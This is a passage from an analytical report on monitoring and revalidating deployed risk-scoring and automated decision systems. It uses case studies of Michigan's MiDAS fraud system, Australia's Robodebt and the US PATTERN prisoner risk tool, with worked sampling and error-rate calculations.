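Comparing incomplete results with predictions for the full period can be misleading. Suppose 12% of a lender's customers default within two years, and a third of those defaults come in the first eight months. A batch of loans that is eight months old will show a default rate of only 4%. An analyst who compares this with the model's two-year prediction of 12% will conclude that the model is too pessimistic, when it may be right.

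The lender can compare batches of loans at the same age. If 4% of earlier loans had defaulted after eight months and 6% of this year's have, the lender has a warning 16 months before the final figures. It could provisionally expect 18% to default eventually, provided the timing of defaults hasn't changed. Missed first payments would give an earlier but less reliable warning. For either comparison, the lender must store each prediction when the model makes it, with the date and the model's version. Scoring old cases again with the current model would test a model that wasn't in use at the time and may have been trained on those same outcomes.

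### When only flagged cases get checked

Council staff who review only high-risk claims can calculate the model's precision, but not how many wrong claims it has missed. If a new kind of error appears among claims with low scores, precision may not change. Retraining makes this worse, because the new model learns only from the cases that the old one selected.

A deployer can deal with this by checking a random sample of unflagged cases. Suppose a council has 50,000 claims. The model flags 5,000, and reviews find that 37% of those, or 1,850, are wrong. The council expects about 5% of the other 45,000 to be wrong as well and wants to know the figure to within two percentage points. For an expected share p and a margin of error e, the sample it needs is about

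n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/e² = 3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95/0.02² ≈ 456.

If the council reviews 460 unflagged claims and finds 23 wrong (5%), it can estimate that the model has missed about 2,250 wrong claims and caught 1,850 out of 4,100, or 45%. Allowing for the margin of error, the true share caught is probably between 37% and 58%. At the £21.43 DWP was paying for each review, the sample would cost about £9,900, compared with £107,000 for the flagged claims.

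That answer is fairly rough, and halving the margin of error would take four times as many reviews. But it can still show whether the model is catching most of the errors or less than half. When errors are very rare, a random sample may contain none. The true rate is then probably below 3/n, where n is the number of cases in the sample, so 300 cases with no errors suggest a rate below about 1%. The council could also sample more heavily from just below the cut-off, where changing the threshold would make the most difference, as long as it gives those cases less weight when calculating the total.

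Reviewers need to check the sampled claims as carefully as the flagged ones, and preferably shouldn't know which are which. Each of the 460 sampled claims represents about 98 others, so one mistake has a large effect on the estimate. DWP's *Housing Benefit Review local authority good practice guide* gives a more extreme example from the department's own accuracy checks, in which one £100-a-week error adds £1.67 million to a national estimate.

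Those checks suggest a cheaper option for DWP, which already reviews a sample of claims to estimate fraud and error across the country and could match those claims to their risk scores. DWP also accepts the principle of sampling cases that would otherwise go unchecked, since it strongly recommends that councils regularly check a small sample of supported accommodation even when they leave it out of their reviews.

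Random checks are harder when outcomes are missing for the people the model flagged. Nobody learns whether a defendant in jail would have committed a crime if released, and no court will release dangerous people at random to find out. However, if a court assigns cases to judges roughly at random, some judges will release people whom others would have held. The outcomes of those released give some information about similar defendants who stayed in jail, but very little about those whom every judge would detain.

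### When using the model changes the outcome

A correct warning can look wrong in the records if staff act on it and prevent the predicted outcome. Suppose a hospital model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without help. Staff treat them all early and prevent half of the deteriorations. The records then show 20 correct flags out of 100, although the model was right about 40. If the hospital retrains the model on these records, the new version will underestimate how serious the warning signs are.

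Reviewing benefit claims has a similar effect, because correcting a claim leaves less for the next review to find. Between September 2018 and April 2019, DWP sent councils 72,000 claims from self-employed people to review. DWP's *LA Welfare Direct 11/2019 Appendix A* (2019) reports that the share of self-employed claimants whose recorded earnings had not changed for a year fell from 52% to 21%. Those reviews changed the claimant's entitlement in 75% of cases. In the national scheme that followed, reviews of self-employed people's earnings changed entitlement in 18% of cases and then in 12%. The later reviews also used different rules to select claims, so the earlier corrections can't account for the whole fall. Nor can such corrections explain the main model's disappointing start, because its success rate was already down to 34% in the first six months and then stayed roughly level.

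The comparison can also make a model seem better than it is. If probation officers watch high-risk people more closely, they will catch more of those people's offences.

Sometimes the deployer can use an outcome that staff have less power to change. A blood culture taken before treatment is a better test of a sepsis alert than whether the patient later died. Recording what staff did after each alert also helps, because analysts can then compare patients who received the same treatment. This comparison is imperfect because doctors usually treat sicker patients differently.

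The cleanest solution is to hide the model's output for a small random group and let staff work as they otherwise would. The outcomes in that group show what happens without the model, and comparing them with outcomes in the remaining cases shows whether the model helps, which precision can't show. As in a silent run, somebody may miss a useful warning, so hiding the output is easiest to defend for cases near the alert threshold, where staff doubt that the alert helps, or during a gradual launch when some wards have to wait for the model anyway. It would be very hard to justify for a patient whom the model rates as almost certain to deteriorate.

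## Complaints, appeals and staff reports as warnings

People affected by a decision often know it is wrong before the deployer has any outcome data. For example, a worker accused of hiding wages knows whether she did. Her appeal, a lawyer's letter or a clerk's complaint can therefore be the earliest evidence that a model is failing. Michigan's unemployment agency received all three kinds of warning about its automated fraud system, but the system still ran for 22 months.

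### How a mismatch in the records became fraud

Before the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) existed, critics thought the state's unemployment agency found too little fraud. Michigan Public's *Audit uncovers costly mistakes and fraud at unemployment office* (2011) reported a state auditor's estimate that mistakes and undetected fraud had cost $260 million. The same year, a new state law paid for fraud-detection software, according to Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*. The agency launched MiDAS in October 2013.

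MiDAS followed programmed rules, which the agency called logic trees. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a lawsuit by claimants, describes how a case proceeded:

1. The program compared employers' records with claims and flagged any discrepancy. An employer's objection that a worker had quit could also lead staff to open a case.
2. It sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. People who had chosen electronic messages had 10 days to reply, and people who used paper had 14.
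3. If no reply came in time, the default was a finding that the claimant had intentionally misled the agency. Certain answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant denied any intent.
4. The agency demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of two to four times the amount.
5. A claimant who did not appeal within 30 days got a demand for payment. If she didn't pay, the agency took her tax refunds and then part of her wages.

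Many of the discrepancies came from a rule that averaged wages. Undark describes a man who earned $9,407.13 in early 2015 before losing his job in February. The agency divided his pay by the 13 weeks of the quarter and concluded that he had earned $723.62 every week, including the weeks when he was out of work, which made his truthful claim look like a lie. The same could happen to almost anyone who lost a job partway through a quarter.

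CSG, the agency's consultant, had recommended averaging when neither the employer nor the claimant supplied good information. It had also advised that an examiner review each decision the software proposed, and that the questionnaire explain the accusation. The agency adopted the averaging but not the safeguards. The new questionnaire left out the facts of the case and did not warn that failing to reply would count as fraud. But CSG also helped write the tender, which asked for software that could decide cases without staff.

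The default made sense only if claimants had seen the questionnaire. Those who had chosen electronic messages got an email telling them to check an online account, which many no longer used once their benefits ended. One woman's benefits stopped in June 2013, and the questionnaire arrived in her account the following May. She didn't answer, and a year later the agency billed her for $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty. She admitted that she had been deleting the agency's emails because she was no longer claiming benefits.

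### Missing records and missing staff

MiDAS lacked some of the evidence it needed. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a reprint of a Detroit Free Press investigation, found signs that the agency had lost or corrupted data while moving them from its 30-year-old mainframe. In one case a landscaping worker had correctly reported quitting his job two months before the launch, but MiDAS still produced a fraud finding. MiDAS also could not read letters and faxes that staff had scanned into a separate filing system. The agency would neither confirm nor deny that the import had failed, so outsiders cannot calculate how many errors came from missing data.

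Meanwhile the agency had cut the staff who might have noticed. Charette reports in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* that it planned to cut more than 400 workers, about a third of the total, and Undark reports that hundreds of those who left had investigated fraud claims. The remaining staff could decide cases themselves but had to use the same logic trees.

### How often the findings were wrong

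Published error rates for MiDAS range from 44% to 93% because they cover different sets of cases.

| Cases | Number reviewed | Findings not upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals that the agency took back from judges, 2015 | 7,328 | 92% |
| First review, 2016: automated findings | 22,427 | 93% |
| Full review, 2017: fully automated, never appealed | 40,195 | 85% |
| Full review, 2017: some human involvement, never appealed | 22,589 | 44% |

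The first row comes from FOX 17's *Thousands of unemployment cases reviewed; 8% affirmed as fraud* (2015) and the second from Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The last two come from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

The most quoted figure, 93%, describes only the first batch, but Kohl's *Automated Stategraft* applies it to more than 60,000 findings. The agency reversed 43,928 of the 62,784 cases in the full review, or 70%, according to SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). If the 40,195 automated cases include the whole first batch, the agency must have reversed about 74% of the other automated cases.

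A claimant could still owe money after a fraud finding was reversed. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. In others, the employer had reported quarterly wages that the person had not earned during the weeks of the claim. The 85% error rate is therefore the share of fraud findings that the agency could not support, and the share of people who had received the right benefits was lower.

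Human reviewers who apply the same rules to the same averaged wages will repeat many of the program's mistakes. Their 44% rate may be lower because they caught some errors, or because the cases referred to them were stronger to begin with.

### The warnings, and who held them

The signs of trouble were spread among people who mostly did not work together. Metro Times, a Detroit weekly, reports that the agency established nearly 27,000 fraud cases in 2014, almost double the number two years earlier. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) describes the state auditor's findings. Much of the information about what happened inside the agency comes from staff testimony that the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan summarised in a later ruling in the *Cahoo* case.

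| When | Signal | Who held it | Why the system kept running | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around the launch | Policy head objects to the fraud rules | Agency directors | They did not act on his advice | District Court |
| Late 2013 onwards | Number of people suspected of fraud rises fivefold | Agency managers | They took it for fraud the old system had missed | Charette |
| Late 2013 onwards | Accused people flood lawyers with calls | Lawyers and legal clinics | They needed time to work out the common cause | Undark |
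| April 2014 onwards | Judges overturn findings and blame MiDAS | Judges, and agency staff at hearings | Each decision settled only one case | Government Technology |
| May and September 2014 | CSG reports problems with imported data | Agency managers | The reports mostly praised the system's efficiency | Government Technology |
| One month of 2014 | About 90% of 260,000 phone calls go unanswered | Call centre | Nobody heard what the callers had to report | Undark |
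| November 2014 onwards | Post office returns letters to accused people | Agency's case files | Staff did not check whether these people knew of the accusation | District Court |
| First year or so | Penalties lift the agency's funds from about $3 million to over $69 million | Agency and state officials | The money looked like a sign of success | Charette |
| April 2015 | Appeal backlog passes 26,000 | Hearing system | Delay postponed the judges' findings | FOX 17 |
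| April 2015 | Claimants sue in federal court | Court and state lawyers | The state asked the court to dismiss the case | Metro Times |
| August 2015 | Staff tell the director that MiDAS finds fraud too often | Director | She switched off automatic fraud findings | District Court |
| September–November 2015 | US Labor Department objects to automated findings | Director | The automatic findings had already stopped | District Court |
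| February 2016 | Auditor reports that judges upheld only 8% of fraud findings | Auditor and public | The report came six months after the shutdown | FOX 17 |

The judges had the best evidence, because they saw the records and heard the claimants. In April 2014 one of them attributed a false finding to a "glitch" in MiDAS, and the agency's representative at the hearing conceded there was no fraud. A judge could cancel the finding under appeal but had no authority over later ones. If MiDAS issued its 40,195 unappealed automated findings at a steady rate, about 28,000 of them came after that decision.

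Debt collectors were also well placed to notice, since many people first learned of the accusation when the agency took their money. The head of the collections unit testified that her staff told callers with questions about the fraud finding itself to hang up and ring customer service. She had no information about the error rate and no power to stop collection.

The policy head and the official in charge of the MiDAS project investigated at least one complaint, that the system tended to treat every overpayment as fraud, and concluded that it did not. The ruling does not describe how they checked. The director, who took over six months after the launch, testified that she had been unaware of any problems and that the system "did what we thought it was to do". She may well have been right about the system, because MiDAS applied the agency's rules as written. A test of whether the software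 met its specification could therefore have found no fault.

Accounts differ on what stopped the automatic findings. The director credited her staff's warnings, Charette credits federal pressure and a lawsuit, and Kohl quotes the software vendor's recollection that officials acted only once newspapers had made the findings a big enough issue. These could all be true. By that summer a television station had been running stories for months, which may have made the director more likely to believe the same complaint from her staff.

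### What the state repaid

In a settlement in early 2017, the agency agreed to several changes, which it described in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). It would send fraud findings by post as well as email, use wage records that it could assign to a particular week, and delay collection while an appeal was pending. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) shows why the delay mattered. It describes a man who appealed on time in December 2014. The hearing office sent his case back to the agency, which took his tax refund in June 2015 and then cleared him in September.

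The agency refunded about $21 million, but people who had lost homes or gone bankrupt also wanted compensation. The Supreme Court's ruling let them sue the state for damages. In January 2024 another Michigan court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). That is roughly $6,700 each before any legal fees. However, in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit ruled for the agency's supervisors because the claimants had not shown that the procedures broke clearly established law.

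People who never saw their notices had the most trouble getting redress. WDET's *Hundreds Still Awaiting Vindication After Being Accused of Unemployment Fraud* (2017) quotes a lawyer who said the agency was still contesting every case in which someone learned of the accusation more than a year late.

### How much of this was drift

The averaging rule and the code that inferred intent from silence were wrong from the first day, so very little of the failure was drift. The organisation around the rules had changed. FAST, the company that built MiDAS, argued in court that the agency had been finding fraud on the basis of unanswered questionnaires before the company became involved, according to *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2022). Even if that is true, the questionnaires under the old system had stated specific facts, and staff had used discretion. CSG had complained that staff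 were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the penalty too harsh. Their reluctance may have protected people from a bad rule, and the agency removed it without recognising what it did. An assumption register might have listed "an examiner will notice if the claimant has a good explanation", with the staff cuts as the sign that this assumption was about to fail.

### Why few appeals prove little

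A wrong decision leads to an appeal only if the person learns of it and then decides to contest it, so an agency that receives few appeals may wrongly conclude that its decisions are mostly right. Suppose a system makes 1,000 false accusations, 30% of the accused see the notice, and 20% of those appeal. The agency will receive 1,000 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 60 appeals, and the other 940 errors (94%) will not be appealed.

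Michigan's actual figures were probably close to this. The agency counted 4,955 fraud cases that ended in an appeal and 62,784 in which nobody had appealed, so appeals resolved about 7% of the total. (It is unclear how the agency counted the appeals it had taken back from the judges.)

A system that is mostly wrong can also produce as many appeals as one that is mostly right. If 850 of 1,000 findings are wrong and 6% of the wrongly accused appeal, they file 51 appeals. If 85 are wrong, but 80% of the wrongly accused see their notices and 75% of those appeal, they also file 51. Worse notices reduce appeals, so a deployer that moves its letters to an online account few people check might see appeals fall and think the model has improved.

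The reversal rate, which is the share of decided appeals that overturn the decision, is more informative because it doesn't fall merely because fewer people see their notices. It has a bias of its own, though, because innocent people are probably more likely to appeal than guilty ones. If e is the share of findings that are wrong, a the share of wrongly accused people who appeal, and g the share of rightly accused people who do, then

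reversal rate = ea / (ea + (1 − e)g),

assuming that the judges are always right. Suppose a is 6% and g is 1%. If 10% of 1,000 findings are wrong, the wrongly accused file six appeals and the others nine, so the reversal rate is 40%, four times the true error rate.

This bias alone cannot explain Michigan's results. Judges declined to uphold 92% of the fraud findings that reached them. Even if the wrongly accused were six times as likely to appeal, the true error rate under the formula would still be about 66%. Judges modified or sent back some of the cases counted in the 92%, so the real figure could be somewhat lower, but it would still be far too high for a system with fourfold penalties.

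The agency also would not have had to wait for thousands of appeals. If judges normally overturned half of its fraud findings, the chance that they would overturn nine or more of the first ten would be 11/1,024, or about 1%. A deployer that sees such a result should properly investigate a random sample of the findings nobody has appealed. With 100 cases and a true error rate of 85%, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points. The agency could have done this in the spring of 2014, and it would have taken a few people a few weeks.

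### Robodebt and the rulings that changed nothing

Australia's government made a similar mistake on a larger scale. From 2016, a programme later known as Robodebt compared welfare recipients' reported earnings with annual income from tax records, spread evenly over 26 fortnights. Somebody who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and then claimed benefits would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those for which she had correctly reported no earnings. As in Michigan, recipients had to prove otherwise. Charette noted in early 2018 that the government insisted the system was working as intended.

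People could appeal against debts raised under the scheme, and some won. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), the result of a public inquiry, describes how members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal set aside debts based on averaged income. In March 2017 one member, Terry Carney, ruled that an average could not by itself prove that a debt existed. His reasoning applied to every debt calculated the same way. The department did not appeal against such rulings, but accepted the loss in each case and continued to average other people's incomes.

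If the department had appealed, the question would have gone to a higher level of the tribunal, which published its decisions. First-level decisions were private, so other claimants and their lawyers could not easily learn of them. The government conceded the point only in November 2019, in a Federal Court case, more than two and a half years after Carney's ruling. It later agreed to repay A$721 million for about 470,000 debts.

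A single ruling that the method itself is unlawful should be enough to make the deployer either challenge the ruling or stop using the method. Reversal rates help when nobody knows why decisions are failing, as in Michigan in early 2014, but they would have been the wrong measure here. The commission recommended that the government set up a system to identify tribunal decisions that raise significant legal or policy issues and bring them to senior staff, and that the tribunal publish the important ones.

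### Making reports usable

A complaint system depends first on its notices. A notice should state the decision, the facts behind it, what will happen if the person does nothing, and how to object. The Michigan state auditor's second report on MiDAS found that the agency had to explain its accusations better, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). The deployer should also measure whether notices arrive. If the post office returns a letter or nobody opens the online message, the case should pause until someone reaches the person another way. If Michigan had tracked the share of fraud findings that came from unanswered questionnaires, managers could have asked much sooner whether so many people were really ignoring a fraud accusation.

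The next requirement is to record why each decision failed. The agency objected, reasonably, that people often bring new facts to a hearing, in which case the original decision may have been fair on the evidence available. Coded reasons can separate those cases from the rest. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the agency finally published such a breakdown for 6,872 reversals among the cases with some staff involvement:

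| Reason for reversal | Share |
|---|---|
| Agency had averaged wages over a quarter | 72% |
| Claimant supplied new information | 15% |
| Information arrived after the decision but was already on file | 7.5% |
| Claimant had not been overpaid | 5% |
| Hearing office returned the case | 0.5% |

A single rule explains nearly three quarters of these reversals, and new information explains less than a sixth. A simple tally of the first hundred reversals could have shown this.

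Reasons are most useful when the deployer also records which rule or model version produced each decision, so that it can calculate a reversal rate for each. Suppose judges review 400 appealed decisions made under one rule and overturn 10%, and review 100 made under another and overturn 90%. The overall reversal rate is 26%, which a manager might tolerate without seeing the problem with the second rule. The deployer can decide in advance, for example, to review all of a rule's decisions, appealed or not, once judges have overturned more than half of the first ten appealed. Such a small sample will cause some false alarms, but checking a sound rule does much less harm than running a bad one for another year.

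Staff such as call handlers, collectors and hearing representatives should be able to record a suspected error in about a minute, using the same codes as for appeals, and one person should read all their reports together. In Michigan, no single office saw the returned letters, the judges' decisions and the collectors' phone calls. Nurses who reported that there were too many sepsis alerts had an easier task, because each saw many alerts and could compare them with the patients.

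Finally, whoever made the report needs an answer saying what somebody checked, what they found and whether anything will change. Michigan's policy head testified that he kept making his recommendations after the agency failed to adopt them. Most employees would probably have stopped much sooner, and the agency could then have mistaken their silence for satisfaction. A written answer also records who knew about the problem and why they decided to do nothing, which gives them a reason to decide more carefully.

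## Revalidating on a schedule

Periodic revalidation repeats a model's original tests on newer cases, whether or not anybody has complained. It can reveal faults that complaints miss, since people can complain only about mistakes they can see. A prisoner may notice that staff have recorded her age wrongly, but not that a risk formula gives age the wrong weight.

The reviewers should neither have built the model nor depend on it, and they need its code, original data and recent results. They test it on the latest cases with outcome data, using the same measures as before. How often they should do this depends on how fast the setting changes and how many cases each round will contain. Some events should bring the next round forward, such as a new version of the model, a change in the law, a new database or a crossed threshold in the assumption register.

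### How PATTERN works

The First Step Act of 2018 required the US Justice Department to build a system for assessing federal prisoners' risk of reoffending. Prisons began using the department's tool, PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs), in January 2020. The Act also requires the attorney general to review and validate the system every year, check it for unwarranted disparities between groups, and publish the results. The National Institute of Justice, the department's research agency, hires outside consultants to do the work.

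PATTERN adds up points for as many as 15 items. In the current version of the main scale for men, being under 26 adds 35 points and being over 60 adds none. A long criminal record can add 40, and completing 11 or more prison programmes takes off 12. This scale predicts any new arrest (apart from most traffic offences) or return to federal custody within three years of release. A second scale predicts arrest for violence, and women have their own version of each. Each scale places a person in a minimum, low, medium or high risk category, and the higher category applies.

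The line between low and medium risk affects when people leave prison. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit towards early release or transfer for every 30 days, and those who stay at minimum or low risk over two assessments in a row earn 15. Over 360 days, they earn 180 days of credit instead of 120. People at medium or high risk must also petition the warden before their credits count, according to *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 report from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

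### What the first review found

The consultants, Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque, started work in August 2020. The National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) describes what they found when they read the developers' code and data.

Some of the errors were misprints in the scoring instructions. On the scale for violence by women, for example, a criminal record could add as many as 20 points, although the developers had intended a maximum of 10. Prison staff had been using the misprinted values.

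The developers had also calculated the weights from data that contained errors. They had used people's age at release, whereas prison staff score age at the time of the assessment, which may be years earlier. They had counted everyone who took part in a programme as having completed it, and had treated each day of work in the prison industries as a separate completed course. A regression estimates all its weights together, so a mistake in one item can distort the others. When the consultants corrected the data and reran the regression, 37 of the 60 weights changed.

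To measure the effect, the consultants and the Bureau of Prisons separately scored everyone in custody on 28 November 2020 under the existing version and a provisional corrected one. The risk category changed for 10.9% of the 122,891 men and 9.8% of the 7,778 women. Among the men, 5,130 crossed the line between low and medium risk, with 2,793 moving down to low and 2,337 moving up to medium or high. Among the women, 348 crossed it, 248 of them upwards.

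Most of this would not have shown up in the totals. The existing version put 45.0% of men in the two lower categories and the corrected version put 45.4%, partly because the consultants had chosen the new boundaries to match the old proportions. Finding out how many people were in the wrong category required comparing the two versions person by person.

The Justice Department argued that the errors had not affected anyone's ability to earn credits, because the pandemic had stopped people from taking part in programmes. But prisons had also used the scores, among other factors, to decide whom to send to home confinement during the pandemic. The argument about credits would also fail today, because the bureau now awards them to eligible people whether or not they take part in a programme, according to GAO. A wrong category can therefore directly change how soon somebody leaves prison.

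The developers had been short of time, because the Act gave the department 210 days to produce the tool and a government shutdown used up some of them. This may explain the mistakes. It also suggests that an independent review of the code would have been most useful before January 2020, while nobody's release yet depended on the scores.

### The formula and the scores people received

A later check found a larger problem. Staff had been calculating scores by hand, and the bureau compared the risk levels they recorded with those its software produced for the same population. The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) reports that the two levels differed for more than 20% of people in custody. That is about twice the share affected by the faulty weights.

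Revalidation can easily miss this kind of error. The consultants test PATTERN by calculating past prisoners' scores from the bureau's records, which shows how well the formula predicts but not whether staff apply it correctly. A review should therefore also recalculate a sample of the scores that staff recorded. In August 2021 the bureau introduced software for reassessments, which should have removed most of the arithmetic mistakes.

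At least one mismatch remained. Prisoners get a slightly lower score if they are studying for a high-school equivalency certificate. The developers did not count people still waiting for a place as studying, but the bureau does. The consultants pointed this out in their 2023 review and again in 2024.

### How well PATTERN ranks people

The most recent review is the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024). It covers 40,293 people released in fiscal 2019 (October 2018 to September 2019). The main measure is AUC, the area under the curve, which the hospital studies call AUROC. For every possible cut-off score, the curve plots the share of people with a new arrest who scored above it against the share of people without one who did. A useless tool gives a diagonal line with an area of 0.5 beneath it, and a perfect one gives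 an area of 1.

PATTERN's AUC for men was .775 on the three-year outcomes. This means that about 78% of the time (counting ties as half), a randomly chosen man who had a new arrest or returned to custody would have a higher score than a randomly chosen man who did neither.

AUC ranged from .745 to .776 across the four scales and follow-up periods of one, two and three years. The consultants call an AUC of .714 or higher strong, a threshold set by convention. If both groups' scores followed bell curves of the same width, an AUC of .714 would mean that their averages were 0.8 standard deviations apart, and the scores would still overlap a great deal.

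PATTERN's risk categories did separate people, though imperfectly. Among men, 9.6% of the minimum-risk group had a new arrest or returned to custody within three years, compared with 31.4% at low risk, 58.9% at medium and 77.5% at high. The other 22.5% of high-risk men had neither outcome.

### An error that grew

A tool with a high AUC can still overestimate a whole group's risk. The consultants tested for this by comparing people of different races who had the same score. The table shows, in percentage points, how each group's probability of a new arrest or return to custody differs from that of white people with the same score. A negative number means that PATTERN overpredicts the group's risk relative to white people.

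| Group | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| **Black** | −6.6 | −7.9 |
| **Hispanic** | −4.3 | −4.4 |
| **Asian** | −9.3 | −9.9 |
| **Native American** | +12.5 | +11.1 |

The figure for Asian women comes from only 96 people and could be due to chance. On the violence scale, by contrast, Black men were 4.9 points more likely than white men with the same score to have a new arrest for violence, so the tool underpredicted their risk.

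The successive reviews also show that overprediction for Black men grew over time. On the main scale, the National Institute of Justice found no significant overprediction among Black men released in fiscal 2014 and 2015, about 2% among those released in 2016, and 3% in 2017. By 2019 it was 6.6 points. The range of AUC across the scales barely changed over the same period, from 0.75–0.79 to 0.745–0.776, so a reviewer who looked only at AUC would have missed the trend.

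PATTERN therefore seems to have both kinds of fault that a review has to tell apart. It overpredicted for Black women from the start, in the data the developers used to build and test it, whereas the overprediction for Black men appeared later. The consultants suggest that changes in groups' arrest rates may have contributed, which would fit the Chicago finding that models trained on one generation predicted too many arrests for the next.

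Groups also fare differently for reasons other than these errors. Among men who stayed free of new arrests, PATTERN had put 41% of Black men and 19% of white men in the medium or high category on the main scale. Part of that gap comes from differences in the items PATTERN counts, such as criminal history. When groups have different base rates, no imperfect tool can give them equal false-alarm rates and also make its risk categories equally accurate for each. But people with the same score should have about the same risk, and PATTERN gave the same scores to groups with different risks.

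### Why the newest evidence was five years old

When the August 2024 review came out, its evidence was between five and six years old. The last people it covered had left prison in September 2019. The consultants had to wait three years to see whether those people were arrested again, and publication took almost two more years.

Reviewers could publish early results while they wait for the full outcomes. Reviewing the tool more often would not shorten that wait. Among men released in fiscal 2019, 28.5% were rearrested or returned to custody within one year and 46.8% within three, so about six in ten of the three-year cases occurred in the first year. The consultants already calculate PATTERN's AUC for both periods, and for men it was .750 on one-year outcomes, close to the .775 on three-year outcomes. An interim report on the one-year results could warn of a problem two years sooner, if it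 compared them only with earlier groups' one-year results.

A single year can also contain too few cases. Only 285 of the 5,157 women in the review had a new arrest for violence within three years. The AUC for that scale was .745, with a margin of error of about .027 either way. If the following year's group were the same size, the margin of error on the difference between the two years would be about .027 × √2, or .038. A fall from .745 to .715 could therefore be due to chance. For outcomes this rare, reviewers should combine several years, although that makes the evidence even older.

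The delay also means that everyone in the published reviews left prison before PATTERN came into use, so the consultants had to calculate what their scores would have been. None of these people had earned credits because of a score. The National Institute of Justice expected the next review to cover people released in fiscal 2020, the first group to include some whom staff had scored. It also warned that the pandemic and the unrest of summer 2020 might have changed policing and arrests, which would make the results harder to interpret.

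That review does not seem to have appeared on time. In January 2026 GAO still described the August 2024 review as the latest, and the Bureau of Prisons listed no newer one for PATTERN. In April 2026 the newest report on the National Institute of Justice's *First Step Act of 2018* page was from September 2024, the month in which the institute reviewed a separate tool for assessing prisoners' needs. By then at least 19 months had passed since the August 2024 review, while the gaps between the four PATTERN reviews had been 11, 15 and 17 months. GAO nevertheless concluded that the department had validated PATTERN every year as the law requires.

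A separate duty to report to Congress each year on the Act as a whole expired in 2025. GAO asked Congress to extend it, but recorded in March 2026 that Congress had not acted. The text the institute quotes sets no end date for the duty to validate PATTERN, though that duty will have little effect if nobody objects when a review is late.

### Finding a fault does not fix it

The PATTERN reviews are thorough and candid, and anyone can read them. The repairs have been slower.

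| Review published | People tested | Main findings | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | None, because the institute postponed the test until it had corrected the tool | Errors in scoring and data | Staff corrected the misprints and rescored 1,745 people |
| December 2021 | Released in fiscal 2014–2017 | AUC 0.75–0.79; growing overprediction for Black men | Attorney general adopted version 1.3 and moved the category boundaries in April 2022 |
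| March 2023 | 37,874 released in fiscal 2018 | AUC 0.76–0.78; overprediction for Black, Hispanic and Asian people | Bureau announced work on reconviction data in September 2023 |
| August 2024 | 40,293 released in fiscal 2019 | AUC .745–.776; overprediction worse for Black men and women | No newer version by January 2026 |

Under the first version of the January 2021 review, the bureau was to reassess all 14,170 people whose category had differed in the comparison. A revised version cut this to the 1,745 people affected by the misprints, because the attorney general had not yet approved the corrected weights. The faulty weights stayed in use until spring 2022, more than two years after launch and about a year and a half after the consultants found the problem.

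There were good reasons to take time, since haste had probably helped to cause the errors, the new weights would put some people in higher risk categories, and a committee of outside experts had to advise on the weights. But the bureau could have protected people in the meantime, for example by treating anyone whom either version rated low risk as low risk until the attorney general decided. That would have given the benefit of the doubt to, at most, the 2,337 men and 248 women whom the corrected version rated higher.

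Overprediction is harder to repair because there is no agreed remedy. In April 2022 the attorney general raised the boundary between low and medium risk on the main scales so that more people would qualify for the extra credit. This narrowed most of the gaps between groups in the share of people who qualified. But people with the same score would still have different risks, and the department acknowledged that the change would not directly correct the overprediction, according to the National Institute of Justice's *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2023).

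The experts and campaigners the department consulted also suggested predicting convictions instead of arrests, since arrests partly reflect where the police patrol and whom they focus on. The bureau is working with the University of California, Berkeley, to obtain the data. In January 2026 GAO reported that it was too soon to tell whether this would succeed, and that officials had not identified an ideal solution.

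A review can make action more likely by assigning each finding an owner, a deadline and a temporary measure to protect people until the repair is ready. If the department had also set a limit beforehand, such as three percentage points of overprediction in any large group, the review of the 2019 releases would have shown a clear breach. Instead, reviewers expressed concern each time and promised further work.

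The bureau expected to replace SENTRY, the database that supplies most of the information for PATTERN scores, in September 2026. That change is the next early trigger for revalidation. Before relying on the new system, the bureau should calculate everyone's score from both databases and investigate each difference, as it did with the two versions in 2020.

### What other rules require

Few rules for deployed models set both a fixed interval and a duty to publish. In their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, American bank supervisors instead told banks to review each model at least once a year to decide whether it was working as intended and whether the existing validation was still sufficient. Banks could conclude that no new tests were needed. The supervisors also called it good practice to repeat the full validation at some fixed interval, and expected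 banks to validate material changes.

This division makes sense for an organisation with hundreds of models, which can use a short yearly review to decide which ones need the expensive work. SR 11-7 also called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with the independence, knowledge and influence to get a model changed. PATTERN's consultants had the independence and knowledge, but only the attorney general could approve a new version. Banks' validation reports normally go to managers and supervisors, so outsiders cannot check them as they can check PATTERN's.

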